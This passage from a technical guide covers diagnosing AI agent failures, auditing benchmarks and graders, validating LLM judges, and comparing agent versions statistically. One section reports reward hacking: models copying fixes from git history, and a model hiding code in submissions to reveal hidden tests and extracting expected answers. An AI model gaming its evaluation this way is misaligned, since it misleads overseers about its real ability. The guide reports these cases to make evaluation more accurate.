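The researchers tested AgentRx on 170 failed runs (the 115 mentioned earlier are from a previous version of the set). The 170 consist of 39 simulated retail conversations, 42 investigations of faults in cloud services, 44 Magentic-One runs and 45 runs from other collections. Annotation took 62.5 hours, or about 22 minutes per run, counting only one reading of each. Three annotators independently labelled 30 of the runs, and their agreement had an average kappa of 0.89.

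AgentRx found the exact step in 42.7% of the retail runs, compared with 18.8% for the Who&When judge, adapted to the same definition. The AgentRx paper reports an average relative improvement of 75% across the sets. Part of this came from a better basic judge, which reached 29.9% on the retail runs without any constraints. AgentRx beat that judge by about 13 points on the retail runs and 10 on the runs from other collections, but only 2 to 4 on the other two sets. Its best result on the cloud runs used a checklist of failure types and no constraints. A diagnosis cost about $0.18 with the cheaper version of AgentRx, compared with $0.05 for the basic judge.

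A violation can also lead the judge to focus on a symptom rather than the original mistake. In one Magentic-One run, an agent wrongly believed it had downloaded a file and planned its work around that file. AgentRx focused on a blocked request at step 51, long after that mistake. The same could happen in the refund run, where a constraint on the amount paid would flag step 11. Only a constraint that compared the agent's notes with the policy would flag step 3.

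### Learning from failed runs

SOAP, a method from Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, avoids most of the labelling by learning from runs that are known to have failed, without labels showing which step was wrong. It passes each step through an open-weight model and records the model's internal representation of that step. Most steps are ordinary even in failed runs, so the patterns shared by these representations mainly reflect ordinary behaviour. SOAP gives a high error score to any step that fits a selected group of these patterns poorly.

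SOAP then corrects for downstream contamination. It uses the model's attention weights to estimate how much each step relied on earlier ones, and calculates

final score = own score + γ × average score of the later steps that relied on it

where the average gives more weight to steps that relied on it more, and γ is between 0 and 1. In the refund run, the payment at step 11 relied on the note at step 3, so a high score for the payment would raise the score of the note. The method still needs some labels, because the researchers used a labelled fifth of the runs to choose its settings.

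*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses labelled failures instead. It compares the wording of the labelled step with that of the other steps in the same run, and learns to rank the labelled one first. AgentScope (Bi and colleagues) turns the transcript into a graph of connected steps, checks it for each type of failure and picks the failure that best explains the outcome. The table compares the three methods with the 2025 step-by-step judge on Who&When runs. None of the methods was given the correct answer to the task.

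| Method | Exact step, short runs | Exact step, Magentic-One runs |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step judge with GPT-4o (2025) | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| AgentScope with DeepSeek-V3.2 (2026) | 36.5% | 25.9% |
| RecordRoute (2026) | 37.5% | not reported |
| SOAP with Qwen3.5-9B (2026) | 47.6% | 34.5% |

Methods have improved a lot since 2025, but the ranking of the newer ones is uncertain because their tests used different portions of the data. SOAP's figure for the long runs comes from test sets of about 29 runs, so it represents roughly ten correct answers.

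Some published figures are much higher, but they come from runs with artificial errors. RecordRoute found the exact step in 90.9% of runs from Who&When Pro. Each of those runs originally succeeded, then failed after one error was inserted, as *ReCast* (2026) explains. This gives reliable labels, but the inserted error may also leave traces that reveal its location. Always choosing the last step is right in 49% of Who&When Pro runs and in under 1% of the 126 short Who&When runs, where the errors are natural. RecordRoute also scored 49% when Duan and colleagues tested it on agent frameworks that it had not seen in training. In another benchmark with inserted errors, *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that choosing the last step with any recorded reasoning located the error 99.7% of the time. The retailer's failures are natural, so it should expect results closer to those in the table.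 On TraceElephant, a set of 218 natural failures, RecordRoute found the exact step in 27% of runs.

### Correcting a step and rerunning

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that a completed transcript cannot show whether an event caused a failure or merely accompanied it. To find out, a team can restore the environment to its state just before the suspected step, replace the action, and let the same agent continue. For the refund run, the team would replace the note at step 3 with "opened goods: deduct 15%" and see how much the agent pays.

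Ma and colleagues tested proposed explanations for Magentic-One's failures by editing its plans or its instructions to individual agents, then rerunning it. The edits made 18% of the failed runs succeed in one set of tasks and 28% in another. The reruns confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the explanations and left the rest undecided. A rerun that fails again doesn't refute an explanation if the agent never carried out the correction.

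Reruns are also a stricter test than the definition of Zhang and colleagues, which assumes that the agent acts correctly after the corrected step. A real agent may still fail after the right correction because it makes a new mistake, and it may succeed by luck after a wrong one. *CausalFlow* (2026) holds a step responsible if at least one of several proposed corrections makes the run succeed. This rule can blame the wrong step when results vary between reruns. If the corrections do nothing and the agent succeeds in 20% of reruns by chance, at least one of five reruns will still succeed 67% of the time.

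*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) therefore adds a control. It reruns the agent five times with the corrected action and five times with the original action, then subtracts the second success rate from the first. If the refund agent pays the right amount in four of five corrected reruns and one of five controls, the correction scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. This is still fairly weak evidence for a single run, because if the correction had no effect, chance would put at least four of the five successes in the corrected group about 10% of the time. Eight successes out of ten against two out of ten would be much stronger evidence, since chance would favor the correction by that much only about 1% of the time.

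Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures in a simulated retailer's back office, where agents handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. Each model read a failed run, averaging 66 steps, and proposed one replacement action. The best model scored 51.3 points, though its lead over the others was not statistically reliable, and there were five failures that no model could repair. These results look better than the exact-step figures partly because models got credit for any correction that worked, even one made after the original mistake. The researchers also chose failures that the agents repeated consistently, so the results may not apply to occasional ones.

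Looking for a single decisive step can hide part of the problem. The refund run failed because the agent misread the policy at step 3 and ignored the warning at step 9. Correcting either would have been enough, but choosing the earliest error identifies only the misreading. The retailer might then rewrite its policy and still have an agent that ignores warnings. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) divides the credit using Shapley values, which average the effect of each correction over every order in which the corrections could be made. In this run, whichever correction is made first fixes the failure and the other adds nothing, so each step gets half the credit. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that this method has been validated only on two synthetic models.

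Some runs contain two errors that are each enough to cause failure, such as refunding the wrong amount and sending it to the wrong card. Correcting only one still leaves the run failing, so testing steps one at a time finds no cause. If no individual correction works, the team should try correcting the suspicious steps together.

A rerun can also mislead if the environment isn't restored exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state and compared what followed with the original run. The continuations differed in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with each other, so comparing the copies would not have revealed the problem. The saved state had left out the position in the sequence of random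 numbers that decided when a tool would fail, and saving it removed the differences. The final scores were the same throughout, and no language model took part, so the effect on real diagnoses is unknown. The retailer can check for this problem by first continuing a few restored runs without any correction and comparing them with the originals.

### When to rely on attribution and when to read

Automatic attribution is more useful for finding patterns across many runs than for explaining one. In the Magentic-One runs, all three of the 2025 judges identified the agent that most often made the decisive error, although they were often wrong about individual runs. The retailer could count errors by kind of step in the same way. If a judge traces 40 of 60 wrong payments to the step where the agent reads the policy, rewriting the policy document is a sensible first repair. Before relying on the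 count, someone should label about 30 of the runs by hand, because a judge that consistently mistakes symptoms for causes will give a misleading total however many runs it reads. The team should then rerun its tasks with the new document to check that the repair works, even if the diagnosis seems plausible.

For a single run, attribution can help a reader choose which steps to read first. RecordRoute's three highest-ranked steps included the labelled error in 78% of the short Who&When runs. But those runs averaged fewer than nine steps, so three steps chosen at random would have included it 35% of the time.

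A person should read the transcript when the failure is serious, when the run is long, when reruns don't confirm the suspected cause, or when the harness or test environment may be at fault. For the refund agent, this includes the transcript of every run that paid the wrong person. Barke and colleagues' annotators needed about 20 minutes for each retail transcript, so at that rate one employee would need about seven hours to read 20 transcripts.

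## Checking the tests and the graders

Some of the failures the retailer reads will turn out to be faults in the test. Suppose in one task a customer wants "the delivery charge" back on an order that came in two parcels. The task's author expected the agent to refund both charges, but version A refunds one and fails. Two members of the refunds desk might well disagree about what the customer meant, so the team can't learn much about the agent from this result.

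### When the test is at fault

Published benchmarks also contain ambiguous tasks like this one. Anthropic's guide gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a set of technical jobs done on the command line. If a task asks for a script without giving a file path, but the tests check only one path, an agent can write a correct script and still fail. The guide suggests that a task is clear enough when two experts would independently reach the same verdict on a result.

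A grader can also reject valid work. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader had rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…, that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness, so no agent could reproduce their results exactly. After Anthropic fixed these problems and used a less constrained harness, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic reports only the combined effect, so we don't know how much of the 53-point gain came from the fixes.

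State left over from earlier trials can raise or lower scores. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history, a record of changes to a project's files, from previous trials. Leftover files or a shortage of memory can also make several trials fail together, so ten failures may have a single cause. The retailer restores its database before every trial, but it should also reset anything else the agent can write to, such as notes on a customer's account.

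Other faults lie in how the test harness runs or scores a task. In the Magentic-One runs described earlier, for example, a script printed answers that no agent had produced. In several tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, agents were told to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction failed and did worse than models that ignored it.

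The retailer can find many of these faults before it tests any agent. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each task, which is a known correct result that should pass every grader. If it fails, the task or a grader is faulty. The team should also test the graders with an "agent" that does nothing. In a task where the right answer is to refuse a refund, doing nothing leaves the database in the correct state, so a grader that checks only the database would pass this agent. Those tasks also need a check that the agent told the customer about the refusal. Once real trials begin, a task that current models fail in every one of many trials is usually broken, according to Anthropic.

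### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

Careful review doesn't remove every fault from a benchmark. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. An agent receives a description of a bug or missing feature and changes the code, which hidden tests then check. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping the ones that seemed sound.

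OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, the ones that o3, an older OpenAI model, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution need not share. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the problem description did not mention, and 5.1% had other faults.

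The tests for one problem import a function called `get_annotation`. The description doesn't include that name, so a working solution that uses a different name fails immediately. Another problem comes from a code change that fixed three separate issues. Its description covers only one, but the tests cover all three.

OpenAI picked problems that a model often failed, and faulty tests are more likely among those, so the figure of 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the 500, and the 362 it left out may include more. The retailer could find broken tasks in the same way, by reviewing the ones its agent fails most often.

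In February 2026 OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It withdrew that advice in July, estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the review. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and OpenAI checked them in two ways. In the first, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. They identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each task and identified 249 (34.1%).

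*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one person's audit of the full set, which put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. OpenAI's estimate is higher partly because it also counts tasks whose tests are too weak to catch an incomplete fix. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Without those tasks, OpenAI's figure would be about 25%, close to the top of the post's range.

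The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks nevertheless rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests explain some of these passes. Others may come from training data that included the solutions. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that was missing from the task description, and the model's recorded reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

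### Passing by exploiting the scorer

An agent can also look up the answer during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Hyrax (2026), a company blog, describes an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix from the git history or the web in 63% of its successful runs. When Cursor closed off the history and restricted web access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The model could apparently solve most of those problems without copying, since retrieved fixes had made up about 55 points of its original score and it lost only 14.

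An agent can get a good score by exploiting the way a test is set up or scored, without doing the task as intended. Researchers often call this reward hacking. METR (2026) uses "cheating" to mean exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

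METR tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the model's cheating.

| How METR counted runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
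| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting the runs as failures underestimates the model if it could have done some of those tasks honestly, while counting them as successes gives it credit for work it never did. Leaving them out removed all the data for several long tasks, which matter most for estimating a long time horizon. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that at 11.3 hours, the model would be roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

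The retailer's test database might have a similar weakness. Suppose it includes a table of the expected refund for each task, and the agent's order-lookup tool can read that table. The agent could then pay the right amount every time without opening the refund policy. The team would notice this only if it read the successful runs too. It should then move the table where the agent can't read it and rerun the affected tasks. Until the reruns are done, it makes sense to count these runs as failures and report their number separately, because the agent won't have an answer table when it deals with real customers.

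### Validating an LLM judge

When a failure mode needs an LLM judge to detect it, the team has to measure the judge's mistakes before using its results.

1. Have people label a set of transcripts for one failure mode, using a definition that annotators already apply consistently. The set must include enough transcripts that show the failure.
2. Divide the set at random. Use one part to write and improve the judge's prompt, and hold the other part back.
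3. When the prompt is final, run the judge on the held-out part and compare its verdicts with the human labels.
4. Repeat this for every failure mode, because a judge that spots false announcements may still miss needless handovers.
5. Run the held-out part again whenever the judge's model or prompt changes.

The held-out part matters because a prompt can overfit the examples the team used to improve it. Suppose the retailer holds back 300 transcripts and gets these results for one failure mode.

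| | Judge flags it | Judge does not |
|---|---|---|
| 100 transcripts with the failure | 80 | 20 |
| 200 transcripts without it | 10 | 190 |

The judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. Its specificity is the share of transcripts without the failure that it does not flag, here 190 of 200, or 0.95. With samples of this size, the true sensitivity could plausibly lie between 0.71 and 0.87, and the true specificity between 0.91 and 0.97. Published results don't always count failure as the positive class, so readers need to check. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), for example, counts a successful run as positive, so its recall (another name for sensitivity) is the share of successes that the judge recognises.

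Overall agreement is a poor substitute for these two numbers. *AgentLTL* (2026) used an LLM judge and a formal check to test whether agents' answers were supported by their transcripts. The two agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 transcripts, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.09, because both labelled most answers unsupported.

Anthropic also recommends using a separate judge for each quality and letting each judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks evidence. The team should decide in advance how to count those answers. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 between a judge and human raters on narrow subgoals, but it counted every case the humans found ambiguous as agreement, which makes the judge look better.

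### How judges perform on agent transcripts

Judges that do well on short transcripts may do badly on long ones. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of AgentRewardBench, a 2025 collection of web-agent runs with expert labels. In the shortest third of the runs, three judges correctly passed between 84% and 88% of the successful runs. In the longest third, they passed only 18% to 48%. Ameur and colleagues did not repeat the analysis, and they caution that it doesn't show that length alone caused the drop. Two of the judges were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so newer judges may do better.

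One response is to ask the judge smaller questions. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) covers agents that operate a computer for hundreds of steps, where each action affects what the agent can do next. Its judge decides which subgoal each step serves, whether that subgoal is feasible at that point, and whether the agent made progress towards it. The team can compare these decisions with human labels step by step. People don't always agree with each other either. In the mobile-agent benchmark, pairs of annotators gave the same verdict on 88.4% of runs.

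Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested judges on a simulated support desk that closely resembles the retailer's. A script handled each case correctly in six steps, and Mohammadi then inserted one fault at a time, producing 300 faulty runs alongside 100 clean ones. A judge that read only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 61% of the faulty runs, but also 33% of the clean ones. Many of the faults, such as a refund without an eligibility check, left the reply unchanged, so this judge could not detect them. It still flagged 34% to 76% of these runs, depending on the type of fault. A team that tested the judge only on faulty runs would have mistaken these flags for detections. A smaller model, asked to check every step, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so its sensitivity was 99% and its specificity was zero.

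When the larger model checked every step, it flagged all 200 of the faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. But it was bad at checking the reply itself. Mohammadi had added one of four invented promises to some replies. The judge caught a promised voucher all eight times, but the other three promises only once in 42 runs. In one case, it approved a reply in which the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription, although nothing in the record mentioned one. The retailer should probably have a separate judge compare each claim in the reply with the record, though Mohammadi did not test this. Using a majority vote of three verdicts tripled the cost and brought no measurable gain, mainly because the verdicts usually contained the same mistakes.

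The step-checking judge did worse on natural failures than on inserted ones. Mohammadi had a model run the support desk for 60 cases, and a rule-based checker found 13 failures. In all 13, the agent had stopped too early. The judge flagged six of them, although it had caught 44 of 50 early stops that Mohammadi had inserted. The sample is small, but the difference is a good reason to validate a judge on failures from the retailer's own agent.

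Mohammadi also found that a judge's verdicts can change even when its model and prompt stay the same. After an update to the software that ran the model, the judge that read only the reply flagged 23 of the 100 clean runs instead of 33. So the retailer should rerun its held-out set after such updates too.

### Turning flags into a true rate

Because the judge makes mistakes, the share of conversations that it flags is not the share that failed. If it flags 10% of this month's conversations, those flags include real failures and false alarms:

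flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and comes from medical screening. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the retailer's figures, the failure rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75, or 6.7%. Of 10,000 conversations, about 667 contain the failure, and the judge flags 533 of them. It also wrongly flags 467 of the other 9,333, so only 53% of its 1,000 flags are correct.

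This estimate is less precise than it looks, because the sensitivity and specificity are also estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that allows for this. For the retailer, the interval runs from about 2% to 10%, and over 90% of the uncertainty comes from the 200 transcripts without the failure. The paper's rule for dividing the labels suggests about 4.5 transcripts without the failure for every one with it, so the retailer should have split its 300 labels into roughly 245 without the failure and 55 with it.

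The retailer could also have ignored the judge and labelled 300 random conversations from this month. If 20 of them showed the failure, the interval would be narrower, from 4.4% to 10.1%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, and also got more precise estimates by counting the human labels directly than by using them to correct any of the judges. But with a judge, the retailer can reuse its labelled set in later months, and the flags help the team find individual failures to read.

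For rare failures, neither the correction nor the flags help much. Suppose 10 of 10,000 conversations are failures, a rate of 0.1%. The judge flags eight of them along with about 500 conversations that are fine, so only 1.6% of its flags are real. It flags 5.08% of all conversations, compared with 5.00% if there were no failures, and the retailer doesn't know the judge's specificity nearly well enough to detect that difference. If the judge flags 4% one month, the formula gives a negative rate. Perfect results on a small test set don't solve this. Mohammadi's step-checking judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of runs had faults, the share of its flags that are real could be anywhere from 55% to 100%. For failures as rare as 0.1%, the retailer should use a code check wherever possible.

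### When a new version fails differently

The correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new conversations as on the labelled set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this assumption when it applies the correction to 65,704 pairs of review comments, using error rates from 164 labelled pairs. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if failures become more or less common. But if the failures start to look different, the judge may catch a larger or smaller share of them, and the correction doesn't account for that.

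Suppose version A has the true rate of 6.7% worked out above. Version B has a true rate of 10%, but it puts its false announcements in the middle of long, friendly messages, and the judge catches only 40% of them. The judge flags 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 8.5% of B's conversations. Corrected with A's error rates, this becomes (0.085 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 4.7%, so B looks better than A although it is worse. Ameur and colleagues give a formula for the error that this introduces:

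error = [true rate × (new sensitivity − old sensitivity) + (1 − true rate) × (old specificity − new specificity)] / (old sensitivity + old specificity − 1)

For version B, this is 0.10 × (0.40 − 0.80) / 0.75, or −5.3 percentage points. When failures are uncommon, small changes in specificity matter even more because they affect nearly every conversation. If specificity fell from 0.95 to 0.93 and nothing else changed, a true rate of 6.7% would appear as 9.2%.

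Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case where the correction made a comparison worse. On a set of biology questions, the model Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval well below zero. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. A different method, which used separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends measuring sensitivity and specificity separately for each model and making weaker claims when they differ or when the judge is poor.

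Fiedler's case involved single answers. For agents, Ameur and colleagues again cite the AgentRewardBench analysis. When it corrected an agent's success rate using the judge's error rates on the other agents, the result could be up to 9.7 points too high or 18.6 points too low. They also simulated four agents that produced different kinds of runs. Correcting all four with the same pair of error rates never ranked them correctly in 250 attempts.

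As a solution, Ameur and colleagues recommend having people label a random sample of the new agent's runs, with a known chance of selection for each run. In its simplest form, this would work as follows for version B. The judge flags 850 of 10,000 conversations. The retailer labels one in five of those (170) and finds 80 real failures, then labels one in 50 of the other 9,150 (183) and finds 12. Each failure in the first group represents five, and each in the second represents 50, so the estimate is 80 × 5 + 12 × 50 = 1,000 failures, or 10%, with an interval of roughly 7% to 13%. This calculation doesn't use the judge's error rates. If the retailer had read only the flagged conversations, it would have missed 600 of the 1,000 failures. It can then add the 353 labelled conversations to its set, so that the judge's next prompt has to work on version B's failures as well as A's.

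## Comparing one version with the next

The retailer can now count its agent's failures with known accuracy, so it can check whether version B fails more often than version A, or in different ways. It first needs an exact record of both versions, because a change to almost any part of an agent can change its results.

### What to record about a version

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines an agent by its prompt, its tools, its model (including version and sampling settings) and the logic that controls its steps. A team that compares scores should also list the grader and the task set, because changing either can change the score even when the agent stays the same.

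| Part | What the retailer records |
|---|---|
| Model | The provider's full name for it, including any date, and the time of each run |
| Prompt | The complete text, including anything the harness adds |
| Reasoning setting | The effort level and temperature that the harness actually sends |
| Tools | Their descriptions, and the version of the software behind them |
| Memory | What the agent carries forward, and when the harness shortens or clears it |
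| Harness | The version of its code, with any limits on steps or time |
| Grader | Its code, the LLM judge's model and prompt, and the current list of failure modes |
| Task set | The tasks, the starting databases, and the model that plays the customer |

Version B is supposed to differ from A only in its model. But "medium" reasoning may mean different amounts in the two models, and a prompt that the engineers refined for A's model may not suit B's. If B does worse, the cause may be a weaker model or a poorly matched prompt. With a complete record, the team can change one part at a time to find out which.

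### How three changes made Claude Code worse

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that its work had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which altered a model.

| Change | In service | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort (medium instead of high) | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
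| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| A limit on the length of the agent's messages | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default effort because the agent sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, lower effort had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic judged the loss in quality worth accepting, but users disagreed. Most users stayed on the default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find, so the change affected most of them.

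When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the harness was meant to clear old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning on every later turn, and the agent kept losing track of why it was doing things. Users saw it forget, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The change had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's staff. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it from the engineers, who needed over a week to find and confirm the cause.

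The length limit was a system prompt instruction for the agent to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in its final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had found no regression. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a wider set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. The post gives no sample size or margin of error. A drop on one evaluation out of several could be chance, but that is less likely when it appears with two models.

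Each change reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, uneven decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. InfoQ (2026) reports that staff were using different builds from the public. It also describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had moved from researching before it edited to editing first, a change that Anthropic's evaluations had missed at first. Anthropic has not confirmed everything in her audit.

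Willison (2026) noted that the models did not cause the problem. Anthropic's programming interface, which gives developers direct access to the models, was unaffected, so a team that tested only the models would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic now plans to run a broad test suite on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to keep measuring the effect of individual lines. More of its staff will use the exact public build. Changes that might reduce quality will get a longer trial period and a gradual release. The case gives the retailer good reason to treat a new default or a single new line in the prompt as a new version.

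### Updates that the provider does not announce

Anthropic could look up what it had changed, but the retailer uses a provider's model and may not know when it changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) points out that a provider can alter a model, its safety policies or the system that serves it without changing the name customers use. It cites an August 2025 incident in which three bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude Sonnet 4, including routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) makes "instability under change" a separate risk category because a product can pass its tests and later get worse without any change to its own code.

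Silent updates are hard to recognise from a few runs. Chishti and colleagues had Sonnet 4 write the same database function on two consecutive days. The first version passed every test, but the second failed a test of safe encoding. They suggest the provider had changed something. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, and some prompts passed in one run and failed in another, so chance could also explain the result.

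They recommend logging the model's identifier and the time with every run. The retailer should also rerun A alongside B, alternating between them, because A's stored results from last month may come from a slightly different model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds a control that compares two samples from the same model. If two runs of A on the same day differ by three points, a three-point difference between A and B is weak evidence. If A today differs from A last month by much more than three points, something outside the retailer's control has probably changed.

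### Reliability over several trials

Two versions of an agent can have the same average success rate but differ in how consistently they succeed. Pass^k measures this consistency. It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all *k* trials at a task, averaged over the tasks. If the success rate on one task is *p*, then pass^k for that task is *p* raised to the power *k*.

| Success rate on individual tasks | Average | pass^3 |
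|---|---|---|
| 75% on every task | 75% | 0.75³ = 42% |
| 100% on half of them, 50% on the other half | 75% | (1³ + 0.5³) / 2 = 56% |

The team has to calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. Cubing the overall success rate gives 42% for both agents, which is wrong for the one that always succeeds on half its tasks. That agent is also easier to fix, because the engineers can look for what its unreliable tasks have in common.

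The team doesn't know *p* and has to estimate it from a limited number of trials. If an agent passes *c* of *n* trials at a task, the estimate of pass^*k* is the share of all groups of *k* trials that contain only passes. This equals C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*. An agent that passes 8 of 10 trials gets 56/120, or 47%, for pass^3. Cubing 0.8 gives 51%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^3 on average.

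A customer with a broken kettle asks for her refund only once, so the average success rate is a better estimate than pass^k of how many customers the retailer serves properly. The retailer can use pass^k to check whether customers with the same problem get the same treatment. Anthropic recommends pass^k for customer-facing agents because customers expect good service every time.

### Comparing results task by task

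Suppose the retailer runs each of its 200 tasks once with each version.

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 152 | 20 |
| A fails | 12 | 16 |

A passes 172 tasks (86%) and B passes 164 (82%), so the pass rate has fallen by 4 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the uncertainty from the difference on each task. That difference is −1 for the 20 tasks that B lost, +1 for the 12 it gained and 0 for the other 168. For pass-or-fail results, the standard error of the average difference is

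√{[(lost + gained)/*n* − *d*²] / *n*}

where *n* is the number of tasks and *d* is the average difference. Here it is √[(0.16 − 0.0016)/200], or 2.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about −9.5 to +1.5 points.

Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of tasks would give a wider interval, from −11.2 to +3.2. Pairing narrows the interval because A and B mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so much of the variation from drawing an easy or hard set cancels out in the difference between their scores. The unpaired calculation counts that variation separately for each version. Pairing requires no extra runs if both versions have run the same tasks.

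The number of tasks whose results change matters as well as the net change in pass rate. If B had lost eight tasks and gained none, the pass rate would also have fallen by 4 points, but the interval would have been −6.7 to −1.3, which is much stronger evidence of a real decline. McNemar's test uses only the tasks that changed and gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if losses and gains were equally likely. For 20 losses and 12 gains, that probability is about 22%.

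So the retailer has shown neither that B is worse nor that it is as good. Bhardwaj adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail for such cases. To show that B is no worse for practical purposes, the team would have to decide beforehand how large a loss is negligible. If it chose 2 points, the whole interval would have to lie above −2.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, offers a shortcut for estimating the paired standard error when only published scores are available. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, the paired standard error with one trial per task was usually close to √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*], the standard error of a single score. For version A this gives 2.5 points, not far from the 2.8 calculated above.

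Detecting a small regression requires a large test suite. If the same share of tasks changed result between versions, the retailer would need about 1,400 tasks, with one trial each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true three-percentage-point drop.

### Repeated trials and related tasks

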